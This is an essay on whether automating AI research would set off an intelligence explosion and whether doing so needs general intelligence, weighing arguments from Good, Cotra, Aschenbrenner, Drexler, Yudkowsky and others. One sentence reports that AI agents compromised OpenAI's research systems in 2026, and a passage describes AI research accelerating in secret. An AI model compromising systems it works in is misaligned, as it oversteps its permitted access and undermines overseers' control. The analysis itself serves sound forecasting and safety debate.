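# Would automating AI research be enough for an intelligence explosion, and does it require general intelligence?

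## What the two questions ask

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up in AI progress, driven by AI itself, that produces years of advances in months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

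Good's argument assumes more than it needs. He supposes a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his conclusion depends only on its skill at designing machines. A machine that was brilliant at designing AI systems but hopeless at law or diplomacy would seem to start the same loop. The modern version of the argument therefore assumes only that AI can automate AI research, and concludes that superintelligence in every field will follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this version widely known in 2024.

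That shortcut exists only if two things are true. First, automating AI research has to be enough to set off an intelligence explosion and carry it all the way to general ability. Second, a machine has to be able to do AI research without already having general intelligence, meaning the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. If AI research requires general intelligence, the argument depends on Good's strong premise again, because the machine that starts the loop can already do nearly everything.

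### What AI researchers do

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and divides this work roughly by job title, though the jobs overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it does not crash, look for bugs, build simulated environments and collect data.

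A single idea needs work from most of these people. One recent example is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which an AI model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) uses it to measure what AI systems can invent unaided. Such an idea typically begins as a hunch. Someone then designs a comparison, say between two small models that get the same data and computation, only one of which uses the new technique. An engineer writes the code and runs it. If the new technique does better, the researchers check whether the gain is real or comes from luck or a bug, and then whether it holds in larger models, since small experiments can mislead about large ones. Only after these checks do they use the technique in a main training run, which can take three months or more.

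Experiment compute is the computation used to test ideas, rather than to do final training runs or serve users. There is never enough of it to test everything, so researchers value "research taste", the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

AI systems already do a good part of this work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), they write and run code, fix research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

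An automated AI researcher here means a system that can replace the human researchers at a leading AI company. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe systems that could handle the whole research cycle on their own, from formulating the question to refining the finished system. Toner and colleagues point out that an AI company also has to raise money, hire people and obtain hardware, but they treat these tasks as outside the core of AI research. The more of the company's work one counts as "AI research", the more plausible it becomes that only a general intelligence could do it all.

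### Why software feeds back faster than chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. Suppose a company's chips can perform 100 units of computation in three months, and training a model of a certain ability takes all 100. If its researchers then find a method that produces an equally good model with 50 units, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The same chips can now do what would once have taken 200 units. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the company's effective compute has risen from 100 to 200. If the company also doubles its number of chips, its effective compute rises to 400.

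In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that software improvements alone have been doubling the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. At that rate, a training run that needed 600 units of computation would need fewer than 100 a year later to get the same result.

If AI systems do the company's research, more efficient training gives it a more capable AI researcher from the same chips. Running a finished model more efficiently gives it more researchers. Chips that could run 1,000 copies can run 2,000 once each copy needs half the computation. Both gains increase the company's capacity for research, which it can use to look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of gain are hard to add together. Counting copies is much easier than estimating how many ordinary researchers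 one better researcher is worth, and even a very large number of mediocre researchers might never replace a single genius.

Better chips also feed back into AI research, but slowly, because they usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost as soon as it has one. A new training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it, but improvements to an existing model avoid most of that wait. This difference in speed is why much of the debate concerns a *software* intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on whether the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, a condition that growth models write as r above 1.

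### Three strengths of "recursive self-improvement"

The usual name for this loop, recursive self-improvement, causes a good deal of confusion. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared the terms used in nearly thirty publications, from Good's paper to June 2026, and found that most had never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, but it has at least three meanings of different strengths. In the weakest, a technology improves itself if it contributes in any way to its own improvement. Cunningham and eight co-authors object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would pass that test. Computer chips do, for example, because engineers design new ones with tools that run on old ones. A middle sense requires the feedback to speed progress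 up, whether or not people still take part. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic calls this the "prosaic" version, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies themselves. The strongest sense requires an AI system to design and build its own successor with full autonomy. Clark and Marina Favaro used the term that way in June 2026, as do AISI's primer and Scribner's (2026) article for a general audience on the news site Axios, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*.

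Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. An AI system might build its successor with no human help and still take longer over each generation than the last, because the easy improvements had run out. A company whose staff still chose every experiment could get faster each year thanks to AI. Cunningham and eight co-authors complain that some writers have treated full automation as if it settled the matter. They prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This is much closer to the question of whether automating AI research would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

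### What "AGI-hard" means

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a task is AGI-hard if no system short of general intelligence can do it fully. "AGI-hard" is a newer term related to "AI-complete", which describes problems that seem to require the whole of general intelligence to solve. Fanya Montalvo modeled "AI-complete" on "NP-complete", a term from computer science. A problem is NP-complete if one can check a proposed solution quickly and can translate every other problem with quickly checkable solutions into it. Filling in a very large sudoku is an example, so a fast method for all such sudokus would also give a fast method for thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic. An NP-hard problem needs to meet only the second condition, the one about translation.

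The term "AGI-hard" borrows from complexity theory, which makes the claim sound firmer than it is. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has proved that a task is AGI-hard, and past guesses have a mixed record. Researchers used to think computer vision was AGI-hard, but then fairly narrow systems learned to recognise faces and read medical scans. They thought the same of language understanding, and the systems that eventually managed it could also do many other things. One could cite vision as a reason to doubt that AI research is AGI-hard, and language as a reason to believe it.

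The comparison can also mislead readers into taking "AGI-hard" as a claim about what AI research can produce, when it is a claim about what a system needs before it can do the research at all. In the mathematical case, solving the hard problem gives you the solutions to all the others. Something similar might hold for AI research, since a good enough AI researcher could perhaps build a system for any other task, but that possibility belongs with the question of whether automating AI research is enough for an intelligence explosion.

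The word "fully" also matters, because AI systems might do nine-tenths of the work at an AI company while the last tenth, perhaps choosing what to work on, still required general intelligence. Fully automating AI research would then be AGI-hard. A rising share of code written by AI systems therefore does not by itself show that a narrow system could do the whole job.

### Four combinations

The other question is whether AI research is the *sufficient* bottleneck on the way to general superintelligence. A bottleneck is a constraint that sets the pace for a whole process. Removing one normally exposes another, just as widening a narrow bridge moves the traffic queue to the next one. A bottleneck is sufficient if removing it alone would be enough. If AI research is the sufficient bottleneck, then once AI systems can do it, no other obstacle needs a separate breakthrough from people. The automated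 researchers would supply whatever skills were still missing and find ways around any shortage of data or chips.

Each question can take either answer, which gives four cases.

| Is AI research AGI-hard? | Is automating it enough? | Which comes first? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The automated researcher can | A narrow route leads to general superintelligence |
| No | No | The automated researcher can | Progress slows down again, or stays fast only in AI research and similar work |
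| Yes | Yes | General intelligence, or both together | An explosion, with no early narrow route to it |
| Yes | No | General intelligence, or both together | General intelligence arrives, and no explosion follows from research alone |

In the top two rows, the automated researcher *can* come first, but it won't necessarily. AI companies train their main models on a wide range of material, so a general system may end up doing a task that a narrow one could do in principle.

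If AI research is AGI-hard, an explosion is still possible, but only after general intelligence arrives, as in Good's original argument. In a 2007 chapter that Cunningham quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, also expected true recursive self-improvement only after an AI had achieved significant general intelligence. The common worry that an AI could be superb at AI research yet fail to produce general ability doesn't apply here, because such an AI would already have general ability. A shortage of compute for experiments, or ideas becoming too hard to find, could still slow the feedback loop and prevent an explosion.

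If AI research can be automated without general intelligence, the argument for an intelligence explosion could still fail in two ways. The feedback loop may slow down, or it may continue without producing general capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for the possibility that only "narrow" capabilities accelerate, and Chan and colleagues note that AI systems could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before they do so generally.

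The answer also affects how much warning the world would get. A system that could do nearly all cognitive work would be hard to overlook once its owner started selling it, though a company might hold it back for a while. A narrow system that could do little besides AI research would have few uses outside the company that built it. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. That could also happen with a general system, but it would be much easier with a narrow one.

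## The argument that automating AI research would be enough

The argument has to get from AI that is good at one kind of work to AI that is better than people at everything. Its main versions since 2022 share six premises:

1. AI research is digital work.
2. Its results are easy to measure.
3. AI companies have the data, the know-how and the motive to automate it.
4. Once one AI system can do the work, a company can cheaply run a great many copies.
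5. The copies make AI software more efficient, which yields more and better automated researchers, and the cycle repeats.
6. Those researchers then solve whatever AI still cannot do.

The claim that automating AI research is *enough* depends on the last three. The others are reasons to expect AI to master this work before most other work. This order matters because if AI research were the last job that AI learned to do, the automated researchers would have nothing left to solve.

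### Why AI research might come early

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), points out that AI research can be done with only a computer and access to a large cluster of chips. Much of biology, by contrast, requires laboratory work, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow and a robot would have to cope with the physical world. Aschenbrenner also considers the AI researcher's job fairly straightforward, and notes that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple. One of them, the residual connection, just adds the input of a layer in a neural network back to its output. The simplicity of these advances is weaker evidence than it looks that the job is straightforward, because a one-line change may have been one of thousands that were possible, nearly all of them useless.

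Measurable results help because they let an AI system learn from its own attempts without a person marking each one. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding came partly from such training. AI agents can do something similar with AI software by changing it, running it and seeing whether the change helps. In biology, feedback is often slower, noisier and more expensive.

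However, some parts of AI research are much easier to score than others. A program can time a training run to the second, but nobody can quickly score a decision to spend six months on a line of research. The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

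The companies' advantages are easier to establish. Their staff know AI research first-hand, the companies have unmatched data on how their researchers work, and the first to automate that work gains an edge over competitors. The companies are also spending heavily. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day, at the prices customers pay.

Safety concerns have only partly interrupted this work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after AI agents compromised its research systems. It then restricted work on its Astra model, and in the following week other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

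### From Cotra to Chan and colleagues

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote a draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that such a system would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She revised this assumption in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). She now thought that AI would probably be transformative if it took over most of the work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and this made AI progress many times faster.

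She reasoned that if people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI developers that made the whole field ten times faster would reduce that to one year. Automating AI research would then lead to automated science, and everything that follows from it, almost as quickly as automating science directly.

The lower bar also meant that Cotra no longer thought transformative AI would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, an ability that had looked very expensive to train. She now expected that ability to come later, after coding models trained on short tasks had sped up AI research enormously. These models could learn inefficiently because they would have so much data, including public code, the companies' own code and perhaps recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code also shows much of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the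 thinking and experimentation behind it.

This is a very pure version of the narrow route, since learning new skills efficiently is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and she listed the lower bar first among her reasons.

Aschenbrenner put the same thought more bluntly in 2024: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." His numbers were also much larger. He calculated that a leading company, which then employed a few hundred researchers, would soon be able to run the equivalent of 100 million. To convey how capable they would be, he asked readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a researcher behind many of OpenAI's most important advances. Before long, the copies might work at 10 or even 100 times human speed.

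He argued that such a workforce could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency was already improving by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Ten years at that rate would give a 100,000-fold gain, about the size of the jump in effective compute from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay coherent, to GPT-4.

The argument requires little from each extra researcher. Aschenbrenner's version requires only that a millionfold increase in research effort make progress ten times faster, which would happen even if the pace of progress rose with just the sixth root of effort. It would not happen if some other input set a firm limit on progress. He considers a shortage of compute for experiments the most important obstacle, but expects automated researchers to get at least ten times as much out of the same chips by choosing and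 running their experiments better.

He is stricter than Cotra about how much of the work AI must do. She spoke of *most* tasks, but he warns that once AI does 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. If AI did its 70% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only about 3.3 times faster. If AI did 90%, the speed-up would still be at most tenfold. A "manyfold" speed-up therefore requires AI to do nearly all of the work, including the parts that are hardest to automate.

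In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defined the idea more exactly as "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA, which could substitute for any remote research and development worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. The definition specifies only the job, so an ASARA system might be useless at medicine or law. The job is still demanding, because the remote workers at an AI company include people who decide what the company should work on. The definition also doesn't settle whether a narrow system could do it. Eth and Davidson's simplified model of what happens next has a workforce of separate "artificial general intelligences", so it works just as well if automated research arrives only with general intelligence.

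Eth and Davidson are much less sure of the outcome than Aschenbrenner. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and guess that full automation, with a workforce they put at millions of top researchers, might cut this to a month or two. They think an explosion would then be at least fairly likely, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

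In September 2026, Chan and colleagues brought the argument to a wider scientific audience with *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is better read as a development of their earlier argument than as independent confirmation of it. It describes "a coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence, but calls that evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Chan and colleagues judged that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but were probably approaching it.

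### How many researchers could a company run?

Training a leading AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number of copies would rise to many millions within a few years.

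Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from tokens, the words or pieces of words in which language models read and write. They divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's working day. OpenAI alone, they say, can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. For the working day, they use a benchmark on which AI systems attempted AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, writing about 500,000 tokens on average. The sum is then

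10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Because the number of tokens in a researcher-day could be about ten times higher or lower, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ researchers in the thousands, so even the bottom of that range would be an increase of several hundredfold.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate combines two ways of measuring a day's work in tokens. One converts the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, into tokens. The other counts the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, and multiplies by eight. Aschenbrenner had made a similar calculation from the price of AI output and the number of chips he expected companies to have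 by 2027.

| Estimate | Tokens generated per day | Tokens in one person's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, for about 2027 | 24 trillion | 144,000 (day and night) | About 200 million, or 100 million with half the chips kept for experiments |
| Epoch AI, from the speed of thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
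| Chan and colleagues | About 10 trillion | 500,000 (50,000 to 5 million) | 20 million (2 to 200 million) |

The estimates differ mainly over how many tokens equal a day of human work, which nobody knows well, and only a little over how many tokens a company can generate. A different method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers.

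These figures are also based on all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, most of which was serving customers. OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT to put 20 million copies to work on research. Epoch AI's count applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

The most important assumption is that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. Chan and colleagues say their figure holds only if this is true. The 500,000 tokens are what the models in the test wrote, which may be far fewer than they would have needed to match a top researcher's day. Eth and Davidson had already warned that the assumption might be wrong. The first systems to match human experts might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case 10 million copies would do the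 work of a few thousand people.

If an expert-level system needed 1,000 times as many tokens, there would be 20,000 automated researchers rather than 20 million. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers, so an extra 20,000 would help but would fall far short of a millionfold increase. Running costs would then fall as software improved, but at the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimate, a thousandfold reduction would take ten doublings, or five years. More chips would shorten the wait, as would any speedup from the automated researchers themselves. Still, the first automated researcher and the large automated workforce could arrive years apart, and accounts of the explosion tend to treat them as arriving together.

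Current use is far below these theoretical capacities. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. That ratio is limited less by chips than by what agents can usefully do under human supervision.

### From more researchers to everything else

A larger workforce produces a burst of progress, but an explosion also requires that progress to enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of automated researchers by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. If better software accounted for the whole fall,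 a 100-fold increase would take between eight months and two years. Better hardware caused some of the fall, so software alone would take longer.

Proponents argue that extra researchers would matter by asking readers to imagine the reverse. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but having ten times as many researchers, or researchers who worked ten times faster, need not speed up progress by as much. A restaurant with ten cooks would be in serious trouble if it lost nine of them, but hiring ninety more might not help much because they would all have to share the same ovens.

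Aschenbrenner argues that even if the loop cannot sustain itself, the one-time jump from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would carry AI through several orders of magnitude of progress before diminishing returns slowed it. This argument depends heavily on the size of the jump, which in turn depends on how much the automated researchers cost to run. If the first automated workforce is small, the case for an explosion rests almost entirely on the loop.

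The quality of researchers matters as well as their number. An automated researcher could read every paper in the field and learn from every experiment the company has run. The company would need to train only one copy in its methods, which it could then duplicate. Aschenbrenner also notes that a company could run fewer copies at higher speed, for example a million copies at about 100 times human speed. That would help with problems whose steps must be done in order, where adding more people does little.

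The last step extends the argument from AI research to other kinds of work. Aschenbrenner allows that the first automated researchers might be unable to do some of this work, but expects them to remove those limitations quickly. His main example is robotics. He says robot hardware is already fairly good and the hard part is the software. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists, so robots need better training methods, which are what AI researchers develop. He expects physical testing and building the first robots to add a few years at most. Once AI can do both intellectual and physical work, he expects progress to spread to the rest of science and industry.

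Cotra's scenario, in which ten years of work shrink to one, also relies on treating whatever AI cannot yet do as unfinished AI research. That is reasonable when a skill is missing because nobody has found the right training method, but less so when the necessary data can come only from slow experiments or long experience in the world. This is one reason to doubt that general ability would follow from automating AI research.

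### The 2024 forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner thought that AI could match or surpass the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. He also gave a slower timetable, in case the last parts of the job proved stubborn:

- In 2026 or 2027, AI would come close to replacing engineers, though with blind spots, and would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027 or 2028, it would automate more than 90% of research and at least triple the pace of progress.
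- In 2028 or 2029, progress would become at least ten times faster and lead to superintelligence.

By late 2026, the start of that slower timetable looks about right, at least on what AI systems can do. OpenAI says it has its automated research intern, and its researchers use its coding agents throughout the day. The systems also have the blind spots the timetable described. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It is much harder to tell whether research as a whole has become 1.5 to 2 times faster.

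The rest of the timetable is still a forecast. It fits well with OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher, and with a tentative extrapolation by Chan and colleagues in which AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. But the target is not evidence that OpenAI will meet it, and the extrapolation assumes that a recent trend will continue.

One part of Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast came true early. His 100 million AI researchers required about 12 trillion tokens a day, half the capacity he expected by 2027, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI was already generating 19 trillion a day. The capacity to run a workforce that large arrived before AI systems that could do the whole job. Cotra's dates now look cautious. In 2022 she gave transformative AI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, but OpenAI now hopes to have the automated researcher she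 regarded as the decisive step in 2028.

### The contested premises

The least disputed parts of the argument are that AI research is digital and that companies have the means and motive to automate it. Few people dispute that software is easy to copy, but the number of copies that could do expert work is uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

The claim that results are easy to measure is only partly true, since it fits writing and testing code much better than choosing what to study, which may be the work that people keep longest. Economists disagree most about whether the loop would speed up. It might not, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and experiments need chips however many researchers there are. The final step, from better AI research to general ability, has received the least analysis relative to its importance to the argument.

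The narrow route depends on AI research being possible without general intelligence, but this assumption is not among the six premises. Cotra's inefficient coding models were meant to be systems that could do AI research without general intelligence.

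## The argument that AI research needs general intelligence

Many people doubt that a system like Cotra's coding models is possible, because they think any machine able to replace the researchers at an AI company would already have general intelligence. People usually call this claim "AGI-hard", but the label fits a much weaker claim equally well.

### Two senses of "AGI-hard"

Suppose an AI system can do all of AI research, including whatever research would eventually lead people to build a general AI. Given enough time, that system could build a general AI. Doing all of AI research is therefore at least as hard as building a general AI. This is the *reduction* sense of "AGI-hard", named after the computer science term for this kind of reasoning.

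In the stricter *competence* sense, a system needs general abilities before it can do AI research. Only this claim rules out a narrow route. The narrow route depends on the reduction claim, because the narrow AI researcher is supposed to eventually build the general AI.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) accepts the reduction claim, granting that people could presumably use a sufficiently advanced set of AI development tools to build a general AI. But he rejects the competence claim, denying that the ability to develop AI implies general ability in any particular system.

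He is right that it does not follow. Making something with an ability does not require having that ability. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not have beaten Lee themselves. Evolution is a more extreme case, since it produced human intelligence without understanding anything. It shows that the reduction claim can be true while the competence claim is false. But evolution took a very long time, so it does not show that a company could build general intelligence within a few years using narrow tools.

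General intelligence includes the ability to *learn* to do nearly all cognitive work, which raises the question of whether an automated researcher that can train a system to practise law has thereby learned law. Drexler sees no need for a sharp line between the two in software, where adding a skill to oneself and building a separate program with that skill are much the same kind of task. On that view, anything that could do all of AI research would count as general by definition, and the competence claim would be true but uninformative. It is more useful to ask what the system can do, or learn about as easily as a person would, *before* it builds anything new, because a company whose AI could build an automated lawyer in a year does not yet have one.

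### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The oldest detailed argument for the competence claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (2007), which he wrote in 2002, he described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. He contrasted it with human culture, which grows ever faster because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, even though the brains doing the work stay the same. Each improvement to a seed AI would also make it better at improving itself.

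Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence had to come first by comparing a less intelligent system to an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Running such a compiler on its own code makes it faster, but it can still apply only the same optimisations, so a second pass achieves nothing. To keep improving, a system has to discover new kinds of improvement after each round. Yudkowsky believed that this required it to understand what each part of a mind is for and how the parts together produce intelligence.

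He conceded, however, that general intelligence might not be strictly necessary, since evolution had managed without it. He also thought that an AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human eyesight, might beat people at programming before it matched them in other areas. He wrote in a July 2006 mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, that many of his opinions had changed since 2002.

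Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) puts the threshold at the point where an AI can do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He guessed that an AI would gain this ability at about the same time as the ability to handle anything people can, though he called the intuition untrustworthy. He also allowed that an AI might reach the threshold through a cascade of improvements that began at a more primitive level, which leaves open the possibility that it starts out narrow.

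The main weakness of the argument is its assumption that an AI would improve by reading and editing its own design, as Yudkowsky imagined. Nobody designs today's AI systems part by part. A training process sets billions of numbers, and researchers understand the result only roughly. They make better systems by changing the training method or the data and seeing what happens. In 2008, a commenter under *Hard Takeoff* predicted that an AI's mind would consist mostly of learned coefficients, with rather little code. The commenter thought this would make it hard for an AI to edit itself, but that the AI could still build a better successor.

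An automated researcher therefore needs to understand training methods, which is a much smaller requirement than understanding minds. The point about the compiler still holds, because a system with a fixed set of tricks will run out of them. To avoid this, the system has to keep inventing new methods in one field, but Yudkowsky's argument does not show that a system able to do so must also be competent in all the others.

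### Drexler's specialised services

Drexler's report describes how AI could improve AI without a general system. He divides AI development into tasks such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and "none requires universal competence". Specialised AI systems could take them over one at a time, speeding up the whole process as they did, even though no single system was improving itself.

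A collection of AI systems could still have general ability even if no single system does. In this model, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, one of the services is developing new ones, so a customer who needs a system for drafting contracts can have one built.

Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. He imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. We would still call this person intelligent, even though they could not learn a new profession. An automated AI researcher might similarly be excellent at its job but bad at learning any other, which would make it a narrow system in the relevant sense.

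Using this model to answer the competence claim has two problems. First, Drexler cites today's AI research community as evidence that loosely connected activities are enough to advance the technology, but that community consists of people, who use their general intelligence to fill the gaps between their specialities. An engineer who finds that a benchmark is measuring the wrong thing can tell the person who wrote it. It is unclear how a community of narrow programs would detect such a mistake. Second, Drexler's model allows people to stay involved in any role, and he expects them to move towards describing tasks and judging results, which may be the parts that need general intelligence.

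The other problem is that AI companies built broad models instead of many specialised tools. Drexler anticipated part of the reason, observing that even a translation system, whose task is narrow, benefits from deep knowledge of the world. AI research probably benefits from it too, since improving a model's medical answers is easier for someone who knows some medicine. But knowing a lot about the world is different from being able to do most jobs.

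### Ideas and strategic choices

A newer argument, from online debates about AI forecasts, focuses on the few decisions that set a company's direction. It divides AI research into routine programming, moderately difficult design and optimisation, new ideas, and high-level choices about which ideas to back. The first reasoning models illustrate the difference between the last two. Someone had to think of training a model to reason at length, and someone had to choose that idea from many others and commit the company to it.

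Those choices depend on how well the senior researchers think, what the major experiments show, and how good the available ideas are. Sceptics argue that an AI without general intelligence can help only with the experiments, by writing the code faster. The experiments would still need chips, and the senior researchers would still need time to think and talk. If programmers became ten times as productive, research might go twice as fast, but not ten times. In the sceptics' view, an AI that could produce better ideas, or reliably pick out the best ones, would itself be a general intelligence.

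The argument is based on a theory about what language models lack. A person facing an unfamiliar problem can build a detailed picture of it from scratch and correct the picture along the way. A language model, on this theory, finds the most similar problem it has seen and fills in the details. This is like covering an irregular shape with paper cut-outs instead of colouring it in with a pencil. With enough cut-outs you can get very close, but a more complicated shape requires a much bigger collection.

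Sceptics who made this argument around the start of 2025 could add that no language model had produced a real innovation, but that is no longer true. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes a project in which mathematicians gave a Gemini model about 700 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. It solved 13 of them, and the mathematicians thought one solution was of some wider interest. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics.

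The lack of earlier innovations was weaker evidence than it looked. If models had started four steps below the average person's inventiveness and moved one step closer with each generation, an observer waiting for a breakthrough would have seen none for several generations, even though progress was steady.

AI's results in mathematics are weaker evidence about its ability to make strategic choices, which are much harder to score than proofs. So the claim that AI cannot have new ideas has lost most of its support, but there is still more support for the claim that it cannot choose well between expensive, uncertain projects. The sceptics have reasons to think that choosing research directions is very hard, but they also need to show that it requires general intelligence, since researchers found that computer vision was hard but did not require it.

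### The chicken-and-egg problem

General intelligence may require a new paradigm, an approach as different from today's as large language models were from what came before. If AI systems are good at refining existing methods but poor at inventing paradigms, people would have to find this new paradigm themselves before they could build an AI that can invent others. A single figure for "the speed of AI research" can therefore mislead, because automation could make most of the work at AI companies five times faster without bringing the new paradigm much closer.

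Both sides' favourite example is belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts, such as diseases and their symptoms, by passing messages between neighbouring points. Judea Pearl presented it in 1982, but a 1960s computer could have run it. Researchers lacked the idea, not the hardware, so even a large number of automated programmers would seem to have been no use in 1970.

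But Robert Gallager had already devised essentially the same method around 1960 for correcting errors in transmitted messages, without seeing that it applied to probability problems in general. Pearl saw the general use, but at first applied the method only to tree-shaped networks, where it gives exact answers. In 1996 Radford Neal recognised that the two methods were the same. A system that could compare every published paper with a given problem might have made the connection decades earlier, without inventing anything.

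AlphaGo provides some further support, because programmers had already used its main ingredients in game-playing programs. The breakthrough was to combine them and discover how well the combination worked. If many paradigms begin this way, automated researchers could find some by using modern chips to test neglected ideas from the literature. But the literature contains far too many possible combinations to test them all, so the researchers would still need to choose well which ones to try.

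Another reply, from Clark, is that AI may not need many radical ideas. He sees AI research as mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Researchers usually make progress by taking a system that works, giving it more data or computation, finding an engineering fix for whatever breaks, and scaling it up again. Ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, come along only occasionally. Much other research consists of rerunning existing experiments with different settings, and AI can do that too.

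Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas. He notes that in the ten years since AlphaGo played Move 37, which no expert expected, no more impressive machine insight has replaced it as the standard example. But he argues that even fairly uncreative systems could keep advancing AI, though more slowly than creative ones. He thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is unclear how much of AI *research* it can automate.

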